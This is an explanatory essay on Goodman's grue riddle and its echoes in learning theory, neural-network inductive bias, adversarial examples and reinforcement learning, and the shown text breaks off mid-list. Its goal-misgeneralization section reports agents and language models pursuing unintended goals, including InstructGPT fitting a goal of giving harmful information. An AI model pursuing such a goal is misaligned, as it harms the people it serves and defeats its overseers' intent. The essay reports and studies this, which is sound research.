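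Suppose that as long as the inquirer sees only green emeralds, she conjectures that all emeralds are green. If they are all green, she never changes her mind. If a blue one appears, she changes her mind once, and she then knows the truth because the color can switch only once.

Now suppose that after one green emerald she conjectures a switch on day 3. If the emerald on day 3 is green, she has to give up this conjecture, and if green ones keep coming, she must eventually conclude that all emeralds are green. A blue one on day 50 would then force her to change her mind again. Schulte and the philosopher Kevin Kelly proved that projecting "green" is the only method that meets all three requirements.

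The argument from changes of mind does not depend on vocabulary, which makes it stronger than the argument from description length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) notes that speakers of the grue language would describe the green method in different words but would agree that it is the one to use. Translation does not alter how many times someone using the method might change their mind.

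However, the result depends on which hypotheses are possible. If the only possibilities are "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" for one fixed t, as in Goodman's original example, then starting with either conjecture may require one change, so the method gives no reason to prefer green. With other possibilities, it can even favour grue. The philosopher David Chart showed this with predicates like "gruegr", which describes emeralds that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, then green for good. A simple example with t fixed has three kinds of hypothesis: emeralds are always green; they are green before t and blue ever after; or they are green before t, blue until any given later date, and green from then on.

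| Colours from t onwards | Changes of mind if one first projects "green" | Changes of mind if one first projects "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Green for good | 0 | 1 |
| Blue for good | 1 | 0 |
| Blue for a while, then green for good | 2 | 1 |

Projecting "grue" now needs at most one change, while projecting "green" may need two. The original list of possibilities consisted of green and all the single departures from green, whereas this one consists of grue and some single departures from grue. Choosing which hypotheses to consider can therefore favor green or grue, just as the dealer's and Mr. Grue's choices of priors did.

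Schulte accepts Chart's example in his reply, *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, and takes it as proof that his method has no bias towards green. He says his theory selects a hypothesis from a given set and does not address which hypotheses belong in the set. He had used the switching hypotheses because they are the ones in Goodman's writings. This is a fair defence of the theory, but Goodman wanted to know why anyone should treat the grue hypothesis differently from the green one, and the answer now depends on which other odd hypotheses are in the set.

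The argument for green also depends on counting every change of mind. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly proposed a weaker standard in 2015: inquirers should mainly avoid abandoning a true hypothesis for a false one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can meet that standard while moving from one false grue hypothesis to the next, provided one never gives up "all emeralds are green" after adopting it. People have practical reasons to avoid changing their theories, but these do not make it more likely that tomorrow's emerald is green.

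### Simplicity and measurement

Scorzato tries to rescue simplicity by limiting the languages in which people may measure it. He begins with an extreme version of Goodman's trick. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" if Ξ is defined as a quantity that is zero exactly when all the theory's equations hold. So if any language is allowed, every theory can be stated about as briefly as any other.

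He answers that a scientific model must specify which quantities scientists can measure directly and how precisely. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A model's complexity is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. When two models fit the existing evidence equally well and one is clearly more complex, scientists should drop the more complex one.

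This excludes "grue" only if Mr. Grue cannot list grueness as a directly measurable quantity. Scorzato requires the result of a single direct measurement to be a value with a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single reading is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose t is midnight, and the dealer first examines a green stone at about that time, with a clock accurate only to within a minute. In ordinary terms, her result is one small region around a colour and a time. In Mr. Grue's terms, that region splits in two, because the stone is either grue and first observed just before t, or bleen and first observed just after. She can therefore work out grueness from a colour and a time but cannot measure it directly, and a model that uses grueness has to include the step of deriving it.

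Mr. Grue could object that someone might build a device that detects grueness directly. Scorzato replies that such a device would either be less precise or need new laws of physics and a new observable quantity. This quantity would have to be added to the ordinary ones, because the grue model must still describe things that stay green through t. The grue model would therefore be either less accurate or longer.

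He extends the idea to less exact subjects with a joke theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Believers need an exception to the ordinary assumption that people rarely lie, because their theory implies that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. They could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and then say that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this term throughout history and science, they would need surveys and records that note whether each person claims to have lived in Bielefeld, and these do not exist.

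This improves on plain description length, because people can choose their words much more freely than what their instruments can measure. It explains well why a working scientist would find "grue" a poor basic term.

The rule still has a weakness, because it limits a language's measured quantities but not its mathematical terms. Someone could introduce a basic mathematical function that changes its value on January 1, 2030, and use it to state the grue hypothesis briefly in terms of colour and date, without claiming to measure grueness. Scorzato requires a model to include its mathematical assumptions, which would presumably include a definition of this function, but the length of that definition depends on the language's other mathematical terms.

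Like the earlier appeal to photocells, the appeal to instruments relies on evidence from before t. Scorzato does not regard this as an objection. He sets out to describe which hypotheses scientists treat as legitimate, and he tests his rule against cases where they broadly agree. He thinks that explaining why the legitimate hypotheses are likely to come true would require solving Hume's problem, which he does not expect anyone to do.

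## Which way does a trained network extrapolate when its data leave the choice open?

When a network's training data fit both a green-like rule and a grue-like one, its inductive bias determines which it learns, whether or not anyone has justified the choice. Researchers can identify that bias by experiment. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about what training data can guarantee, and one of these closely resembles Goodman's riddle.

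### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has a record of stones observed before t, and three more stones, each green or blue, will appear later. Their colors can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and the record is consistent with all eight.

| Colours of the three new stones | Right if one guesses green each time | Right if one guesses blue each time |
|---|---|---|
| green, green, green | 3 | 0 |
| green, green, blue | 2 | 1 |
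| green, blue, green | 2 | 1 |
| green, blue, blue | 1 | 2 |
| blue, green, green | 2 | 1 |
| blue, green, blue | 1 | 2 |
| blue, blue, green | 1 | 2 |
| blue, blue, blue | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A mixed guess such as green, blue, green also averages 1.5. Each stone is green in four rows and blue in the other four, so any guess about it is right in half of them.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that every learner has an accuracy of 50% on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. A related theorem, which does not average over problems, shows that for every learner there is some problem on which it probably does badly while another learner does perfectly.

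Machine-learning researchers usually trace these results to Hume. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, quotes three who do, including Wolpert, and argues that they should trace them to Goodman instead. The proof takes any rule C that a learner gets right and constructs a second rule, C′, which agrees with C on every training example and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. The learner's gain over random guessing if C is true equals its loss if C′ is true. Goodman constructed "grue" in the same way. Lauc adds that the theorem implies that the same data support too many conclusions, which was Goodman's complaint, and not that people can learn nothing from data.

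He is right about the construction, but the parallel is loose elsewhere, as he partly acknowledges. Goodman needed only one rival to "all emeralds are green", whereas the theorem covers every learner and every rule. Goodman also wanted to separate projectible predicates from the rest, while Wolpert wanted to show that no algorithm is best for everything. Finally, the averages are equal only if the set of possible rules is closed under permutation, which is true of very few sets. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling a rule's answers among the cases always gives another rule in the set.

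The proof also differs from Goodman's argument by averaging over all continuations of the record with equal weight. Goodman took it for granted that they don't deserve equal weight, and asked why. If they did, the observed stones would provide no information about the unobserved ones. That conclusion is close to Hume's, so the researchers who credit Hume are partly right, even though the proof uses Goodman's device to reach it.

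### A guarantee that also covers grue

Learning theory gets more encouraging results by starting from a limited list of hypotheses. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework in which one can calculate how many examples are enough. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses on the list, ε the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ the risk of failure it will tolerate. The basic bound is

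m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

If the learner draws m cases independently at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list that fits all m cases will be correct on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases from the same source.

For a list of 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, with ε and δ both 1%, ln(|H|/δ) is about 18.47 and m, the number of cases needed, is about 1,847. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives the short proof. A hypothesis that is wrong about more than 1% of cases fits any one random case with a probability below 0.99, so it fits all 1,847 with a probability below 0.99¹⁸⁴⁷, or about 9 in a billion. Even if all million hypotheses were that bad, the chance that any of them fit every case would be below 1%. Doubling the length of the list adds only about 69 to m.

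Now suppose the dealer's list includes both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". She examines 1,847 emeralds before t, and all are green, so both hypotheses fit. The bound correctly implies that both are probably at least 99% accurate for emeralds from her source, since that source contains only emeralds observed before t and both hypotheses are perfectly accurate about those. The hypotheses disagree about every emerald first observed after t, but the bound does not apply to those emeralds because none can come from her source. If even one in twenty emeralds from her source had been first observed after t, the sample would almost certainly have included some, and they would have refuted at least one of the hypotheses.

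Aaronson considers this restriction the most serious drawback of the basic theory. He compares the learner it describes to a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems. The theory does not describe a physicist who predicts something different in kind from anything yet observed.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, write that learning theory answers Goodman by assuming Occam's razor. Many methods in the field do assume it, but the bound requires only a short list of hypotheses drawn up in advance, whatever they are. A million grue-like hypotheses, each with its own date, would receive the same guarantee as a million ordinary ones.

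### One learner, two encodings

To find out what a learner does beyond its training data, one has to look at how it learns. The smallest useful example has two inputs. An assistant in the dealer's shop puts green stones in tray 1 and blue stones in tray 0, and a learner tries to copy her. The learner receives a colour bit c, which is 1 for green and 0 for blue, and a time bit s, which is 0 if somebody observed the stone before t and 1 otherwise. All the training stones are from before t, so s is always 0, and the correct label, the tray number, always equals c. The data fit the rule "tray 1 if green" and the rule "tray 1 if grue". (The dealer was predicting a stone's colour. This learner sees the colour and predicts something that has so far gone with it.)

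The learner is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

output = u·c + v·s.

Both weights start at zero. After each stone, the training procedure changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own input:

- new u = u + ½ (label − output)·c
- new v = v + ½ (label − output)·s

The first green stone has c = 1 and label 1, and the output is 0, so u rises to 0.5. Further green stones raise it to 0.75, then 0.875, and on towards 1. Blue stones have c = 0 and label 0, and leave u unchanged. The change to v is always multiplied by s, which is 0, so v, the weight on s, gets no gradient and never moves. Training therefore ends with the rule "output = c". When s becomes 1, the learner still puts green stones in tray 1, so it projects "green".

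Next, we replace c with g = c XOR s, which is 1 if exactly one of c and s is 1. So g is 1 for grue stones and 0 for bleen ones.

| Stone | c | s | g | Tray if the inputs are c and s | Tray if the inputs are g and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, observed before t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, observed before t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, first observed after t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, first observed after t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

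In the first two rows, g equals c, so the two training files are identical. The learner is also the same, so it ends with the same weights, 1 and 0. But its rule is now "output = g". After t it puts blue stones in tray 1 and green ones in tray 0, so it projects "grue".

The simplicity of a rule thus depends on how the inputs are encoded, just as it depended earlier on the description language. With c as an input, "tray 1 if green" needs one weight, while the grue rule needs a more complicated formula, c + s − 2cs. With g as an input instead, the grue rule needs one weight and the green rule needs the more complicated formula.

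The result depends more on the learner's starting weights than on which rules it can express. No linear formula in c and s expresses the grue rule, but a learner that also has a weight on the product cs can express both rules. The product is 0 throughout training, so its weight also stays at zero, and the learner ends with the same rule as before. If the weight on s had started at 1 and the weight on cs at −2, training would have changed neither, and a learner that received c and s would have projected "grue".

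Even the digits used to encode the inputs can affect how the network extrapolates. Suppose the inputs use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, with time +1 before t and −1 afterwards, and suppose all the training stones are green, with colour +1 and label +1. Training then changes the colour weight and the time weight by equal amounts, and both end at ½. A green stone first observed after t gets the output ½ − ½ = 0, halfway between the two trays.

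Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study this complication in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. In a linear network, an input that is always +1 acts like a constant, and its weights get the same updates as the network's own constant terms. They prove that in two kinds of linear network, under certain conditions that include small starting weights, the constant in the last layer supplies nearly all of the constant part of the output. The learned rule then almost ignores the unvarying input, much as in the example with 0 and 1.

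### Transformers with half the cases missing

Abbe and colleagues also tested larger networks, including a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Their inputs were strings of fifteen values, each +1 or −1. In this notation, multiplying two values does the work of XOR, up to a change of sign. One target was

x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀,

which depends only on the first three values. The researchers trained on all 16,384 strings in which x₀x₁x₂ = 1 and withheld the other half. In the training half, x₀x₁ always equals x₂, x₁x₂ equals x₀, and x₂x₀ equals x₁. A formula without any products, x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁, therefore fits just as well.

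The transformer fitted all its training data and, on average over ten runs, ended up very close to the formula without products. In the withheld half, each product is the negative of the single value that had replaced it, so the network's answers there were close to the target's with the sign reversed, which is about as wrong as possible.

The researchers call this a bias towards low degree, where the degree of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies together. They prove that the bias exists in a simplified network whose first layer stays random, and find a weaker form in some other networks. Very large training steps also weakened it.

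The tray example fits this pattern. If time is coded as +1 before t, the green rule is the colour input, of degree 1, and the grue rule is colour times time, of degree 2, so one would expect the transformer to project "green". If the first input were grueness instead of colour, the grue rule would have degree 1, and one would expect "grue" to be projected. In the experiment, nothing in the training data showed that the researchers regarded the formula with products as the right one, and the network learned the formula that was simpler in terms of its inputs.

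### Why networks favour simple functions

A bias towards simple functions could come from the training procedure or from the network's design. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for it in untrained networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). A network's weights determine which function it computes, but many settings of the weights give the same function. Randomly chosen weights are more likely to give a function that corresponds to more settings. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that this probability falls exponentially as the function's complexity rises.

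This suggested an explanation of why large networks predict well, but the researchers could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). In networks with ten layers of forty units and a tanh response curve, spreading the random starting weights more widely weakens the preference for simple functions.

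The task was to learn functions that take seven bits and return one bit. The researchers used 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the test cases. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points until every training answer was correct. They also simulated an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit.

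| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread of starting weights, strong bias | Low test error | Poor |
| Wide spread of starting weights, weaker bias | Much higher test error | Poor |
| No bias | No better than chance | No better than chance |

The unbiased learner illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. Of the two networks, the one with the wide spread had the weaker bias, but it still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions, since the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the other network, the probability of a function was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), which cancels this growth, so simple and complex functions were about equally likely as groups.

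Training mostly preserved these preferences. The trained networks learned functions close to those the researchers predicted by combining the untrained network's probabilities with the requirement of fitting the data. On two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of objects, a wider spread again went with worse predictions. So there is good evidence that this bias explains much of the networks' success, at least for networks of this basic type.

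However, these experiments measure complexity relative to the input bits. Mingard and colleagues list a function's outputs in a fixed order of its inputs and measure how far the resulting string of 128 digits can be compressed. In a two-input example, with the cases (s, c) listed in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the green rule gives 0101, which repeats a pattern, and the grue rule gives 0110, which doesn't. If the inputs are s and g instead, the grue rule gives 0101 and the green rule gives 0110.

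The researchers report that other measures of complexity give similar results. But the dependence on encoding would remain under any measure, because a network with given weights computes the same function of its inputs whatever those inputs stand for. Suppose a random network is a thousand times more likely to compute "output = first input" than "output = first input XOR second input". Then green is a thousand times more likely than grue when the first input is c, and a thousand times less likely when the first input is g.

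Tests on transformers have mostly measured sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs, once the inputs are long enough. In their experiments, the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training. Transformers reliably learned to report whether most of the bits in a string were 1s, but in practice they fail to learn whether the number of 1s is even, where every flip changes the answer.

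With inputs c and s, the green rule has sensitivity 1 everywhere, because only flipping c changes the answer. The grue rule has sensitivity 2, because flipping either bit changes it. Earlier experiments found that transformers tend towards functions of low average sensitivity, which here favours the green rule. The new theorem does not distinguish the two rules, because under both of them every input has at least one bit whose flip changes the answer. If g replaces c as an input, the green rule has sensitivity 2 and the grue rule has sensitivity 1.

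The bias can also lead a transformer to the wrong answer. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 3,200 randomly generated functions, each depending on only a few bits of the input string. They flipped some bits of the training strings at random, then tested the transformers on clean strings. The transformers predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but generally failed to learn the true function.

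That could have happened just because a different function predicts noisy data better. So the researchers constructed a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one fitted the noisy data about equally well. The transformers learned the less sensitive one. When the researchers penalised low sensitivity during training, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the penalty was within a narrow range. This is fairly direct evidence that the bias towards low sensitivity caused the error.

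A neural network need not favour simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 design whose specialised response curves bias it towards complex ones.

### Do the data share the bias?

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the functions people want networks to learn are simple. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they usually are. They think the no-free-lunch theorem has little relevance to practice because it gives equal weight to every possible set of labels. Almost all of these sets are random and no program can compress them, whereas the labels in real datasets compress well. They showed this by compressing real labels with trained networks, counting the size of each compressed network in the total.

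They also tested whether a network's bias suits data the network wasn't designed for. Convolutional networks are built for images and exploit the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be related. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no particular relation to each other, but the networks still predicted well. By their calculation, a preference for simple rules accounts for almost all of this success.

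Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetical formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 (released in 2020) assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from human text, but versions of the smaller GPT-2 with random weights, which had seen no text, also produced simple, repetitive strings of bits much more often than chance would.

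The match between networks and data may be less general than this suggests. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced a transformer's fixed response curves with curves fitted to a particular task. On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the altered networks learned two to three times as fast, and on some others they generalised where the standard design had failed. Most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks of this kind, where many altered networks did worse than a standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over well. So the standard bias seems to suit language better than arithmetic, and "simple" probably covers several preferences, some of which a network can have without the others.

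Still, Goldblum and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that learning from data is hopeless, and part of an answer about encodings. If someone encrypted every photograph before training, the rule for telling cats from dogs would be extremely complicated when stated in terms of the encrypted inputs, and a network would probably learn very little. The observed data are therefore enough to show that the ordinary encoding of photographs is better than the encrypted one.

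These findings are not enough to show that c is better than g. Goldblum and colleagues measure complexity in a fixed language, as one must, and every dataset they compress consists of past observations. In records from before t, the columns for c and g are identical, so they compress equally well. The long success of simple rules gives reason to expect that the next stones will also follow a simple rule, but "output = c" and "output = g" are each simple in their own encoding. Mingard and colleagues explain why a network ends up with the rule that is simple in terms of its inputs, and Goldblum and colleagues explain why that has worked so far, but neither explanation establishes which inputs will keep working after t.

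### Sensors and clocks

Engineers favor c over g from the start. The photocell described earlier produces c from the light alone, while a sensor for g would also need a clock and a record of past observations, so an engineer would build one only on purpose. The learner in the example also receives s, which requires a clock and a record too, but the sensor for c works without them.

This is a strong practical reason to expect a network with a camera to project "green". It comes from physics and not from the network's preference for simplicity, which would equally have led a network with a grue sensor to project "grue". Like the earlier appeals to instruments, this reason relies on evidence from before t.

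It also covers only inputs that come directly from a sensor. Many networks work from databases, where the encoding is a human convention and can change suddenly. Suppose a warehouse records green stones as 1 and blue stones as 0, and a software update on January 1, 2030 swaps the two codes for all new stock. From that day, the colour column contains g. A network trained on the old records will send new green stones to the tray for blue ones, although every sensor in the building still detects green. The old records contain no sign of the change, so someone would have to read the update's notes to prevent the mistake.

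## Have trained predictors learned gerrymandered concepts?

The stone sorter had two inputs, so the rules that fitted its data were easy to write down. A network that classifies photographs has thousands of inputs, and nobody can list all the rules that fit its training set. Researchers test which rule it follows by using cases where the likely rules give different results.

### Patterns that people cannot see

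An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a panda photograph that a network labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers changed its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks making such errors were using real regularities in the photographs that people cannot see, whereas many researchers took the errors for flaws in the networks.

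In their terms, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f is a feature scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that high values tend to go with cats and low values with dogs. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an adversary changes each image, within a small limit, to make f as misleading as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

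To find out how much non-robust features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way and used it to build a new training set. For each photograph they picked a class at random, say "dog" for a picture of a cat. They changed the pixels slightly until the classifier output "dog", then labelled the picture "dog". To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a second network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

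In another version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every cat might be labeled a "dog". The features people can see in the pictures are then misleading, because a network that learned what these "dogs" look like would call every cat in the test a dog.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
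| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The second network did much better, even though only the slight adjustments connected its training pictures to the right answers. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Mr. Grue could similarly say that green is no more natural to him than grue.

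Non-robust features are gerrymandered, in that people see no reason to group the images that share them. But there is better evidence for them than for "grue". Observing stones before t cannot support "grue" over "green", whereas the second network used non-robust features to classify photographs it had never seen, and was mostly right. A cat's appearance and the faint pattern in the pixels of its photograph are different properties that usually occur together, but an adversary can change one without the other.

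Buckner uses the result to question Quine's answer to Goodman. Quine's appeal to evolution gives people some reason to trust the predicates they find natural, but it doesn't show that other predicates are not projectible. Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow the innate sense of similarity. Buckner therefore asks whether networks might give science a different starting point, with features that no person can grasp. He speculates that this may already be happening where networks predict how proteins fold. In its first prediction contest, the AlphaFold network beat the best human-designed models on 40 of 43 test proteins.

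### Real features or artefacts?

A feature can be useful for prediction without belonging to the objects in an image. Buckner calls such a feature an artefact if the method of processing introduces it. For example, a lens flare shows roughly where the sun was, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the sun. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through a particular forest where sunlight flickered between the trees, so a migraine was a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day even though it was not a feature of the forest.

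However, a feature isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Buckner suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else. Curing the migraine, for instance, would change what the sufferer sees but not the forest itself. Both tests are sensible, but the first would not exclude "grue", because every method that picks out green emeralds before t also picks out grue ones.

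Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared how well different learning methods can use robust and non-robust features. They extracted non-robust features from an ordinary classifier and robust ones from a classifier trained to resist adversaries, then made training images from each. They gave these images to methods that learn without labels, including a diffusion model, which learns to restore pictures from random noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each method had learned, as a share of its accuracy after training on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.141 with the diffusion model. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively.

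Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That may be too strong, because they took the features from classifiers trained on labels, and a pattern that separates cats from dogs need not help restore a noisy picture. Still, visible features passed the same test that non-robust features failed, which is some evidence that the non-robust features are artefacts.

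Later work has found that adversarial examples have more than one cause. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and again got good accuracy on ordinary images. They then trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether images altered to fool the original also changed the copies' answers. When the alterations were very small, a sizeable share of the successful ones exploited quirks of the original network, while larger alterations mostly changed features that all the copies used.

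Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for a cause inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. In small artificial networks, they could predict from the overlaps which attacks would work best. As the arrangements of features in two networks became more alike, the share of attacks on one that also fooled the other rose from 5% to 98%.

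This matters for Buckner's question because Ilyas and colleagues attributed such transfer to real patterns in the data that different networks all learn. Transfer could also happen because networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways, which would be closer to an artefact. The relabelling experiment is harder to explain this way, because the second network did well on unaltered photographs. The two accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training a network to resist adversaries makes it drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. In an artificial dataset where the non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those.

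Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image. Non-robust features alone gave 59.24% accuracy on tissue samples, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing. To test whether non-robust features keep working when images change without an adversary, they also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to rely mainly on robust features, both on clean images and on images with blur, noise or altered contrast.

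| Images | Ordinary network | Network relying mainly on robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue samples, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On four of the five kinds of image, the networks that relied on robust features performed better on corrupted images; the pneumonia images were the exception. This is more like grue than the original finding is, because a feature that fits every image from one source fails on images from another. Unlike the dealer, a hospital can test for this failure now by blurring some of its images.

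Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that non-robust features can mislead a network even on unaltered photographs. An ordinary network was wrong and a robust one right on about 4% to 5% of the 50,000 test images in ImageNet. For one pair of networks, only the robust network was right on 2,140 images, and only the ordinary network was right on 5,002. Removing fine detail from the 2,140 images corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 31.8% of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two imperfect classifiers disagree about some images, and since the ordinary network had got all 2,140 wrong, any change to them could only raise its score.

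### Goals that coincide in training

Some networks choose actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The agent's rule for acting has to fit the rewards it received, but more than one goal may fit them.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

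An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often on its way through a level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin on 59.13% of them. A crude program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it on 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from dodging monsters.

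The two goals are related as green and grue are, since they agree on every training level and disagree later. But "go right" is not gerrymandered, and it is arguably simpler than "get the coin", which requires the agent to recognise a small object wherever it lies. If a bias towards simple rules played a part, it favoured the goal the researchers did not intend.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels. Likewise, a network can learn a rule that depends on a date if its training data include cases from before and after that date, but in a true grue case all the training cases come from before the date.

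Even a clear failure like this leaves it uncertain which goal the agent has learned. Because the level ends at a wall, the agent might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. So the researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 trials where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going. But the part of the system that estimates future reward, which helps to train the part that acts, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced two different rules in one system, and neither was about the coin.

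In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers then offered them a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went to the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because colour and shape are both ordinary properties and the agents had no evidence in training about which one mattered. The young children in the word-learning experiments came to prefer shape, but they had learned from examples in which shape mattered.

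The goals do not have to coincide perfectly during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Monsters were almost always present in the short training games, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had included some evidence against this habit, but not enough to remove it.

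Shah and colleagues define the problem so that it also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and each example included questions to the user about both values before the answer. The examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". With one or three unknowns, Gopher behaved as intended. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" before the answer 8.

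Gopher is an old model, and current ones would presumably just answer. The researchers' other language-model example is less trivial. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but its behaviour also fitted the goal of being informative even when the information was harmful. Such a rule would be hard to detect from harmless questions alone, because both goals lead to the same answers to those questions. As in the coin game, people can easily state and understand these unintended rules.

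### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A predictor may also do its task almost perfectly and still group cases differently from people. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also governs much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

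They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems extremely well, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. To find out what it had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must favour some continuations of its data over others, and the probe tests whether a network favours the ones that a given theory allows. In its simplest form it has five steps:

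1. Choose a candidate world model, meaning a theory of which state each input represents.
2. Assign an output of 0 or 1 to each state at random, and make a small dataset of inputs with these outputs.
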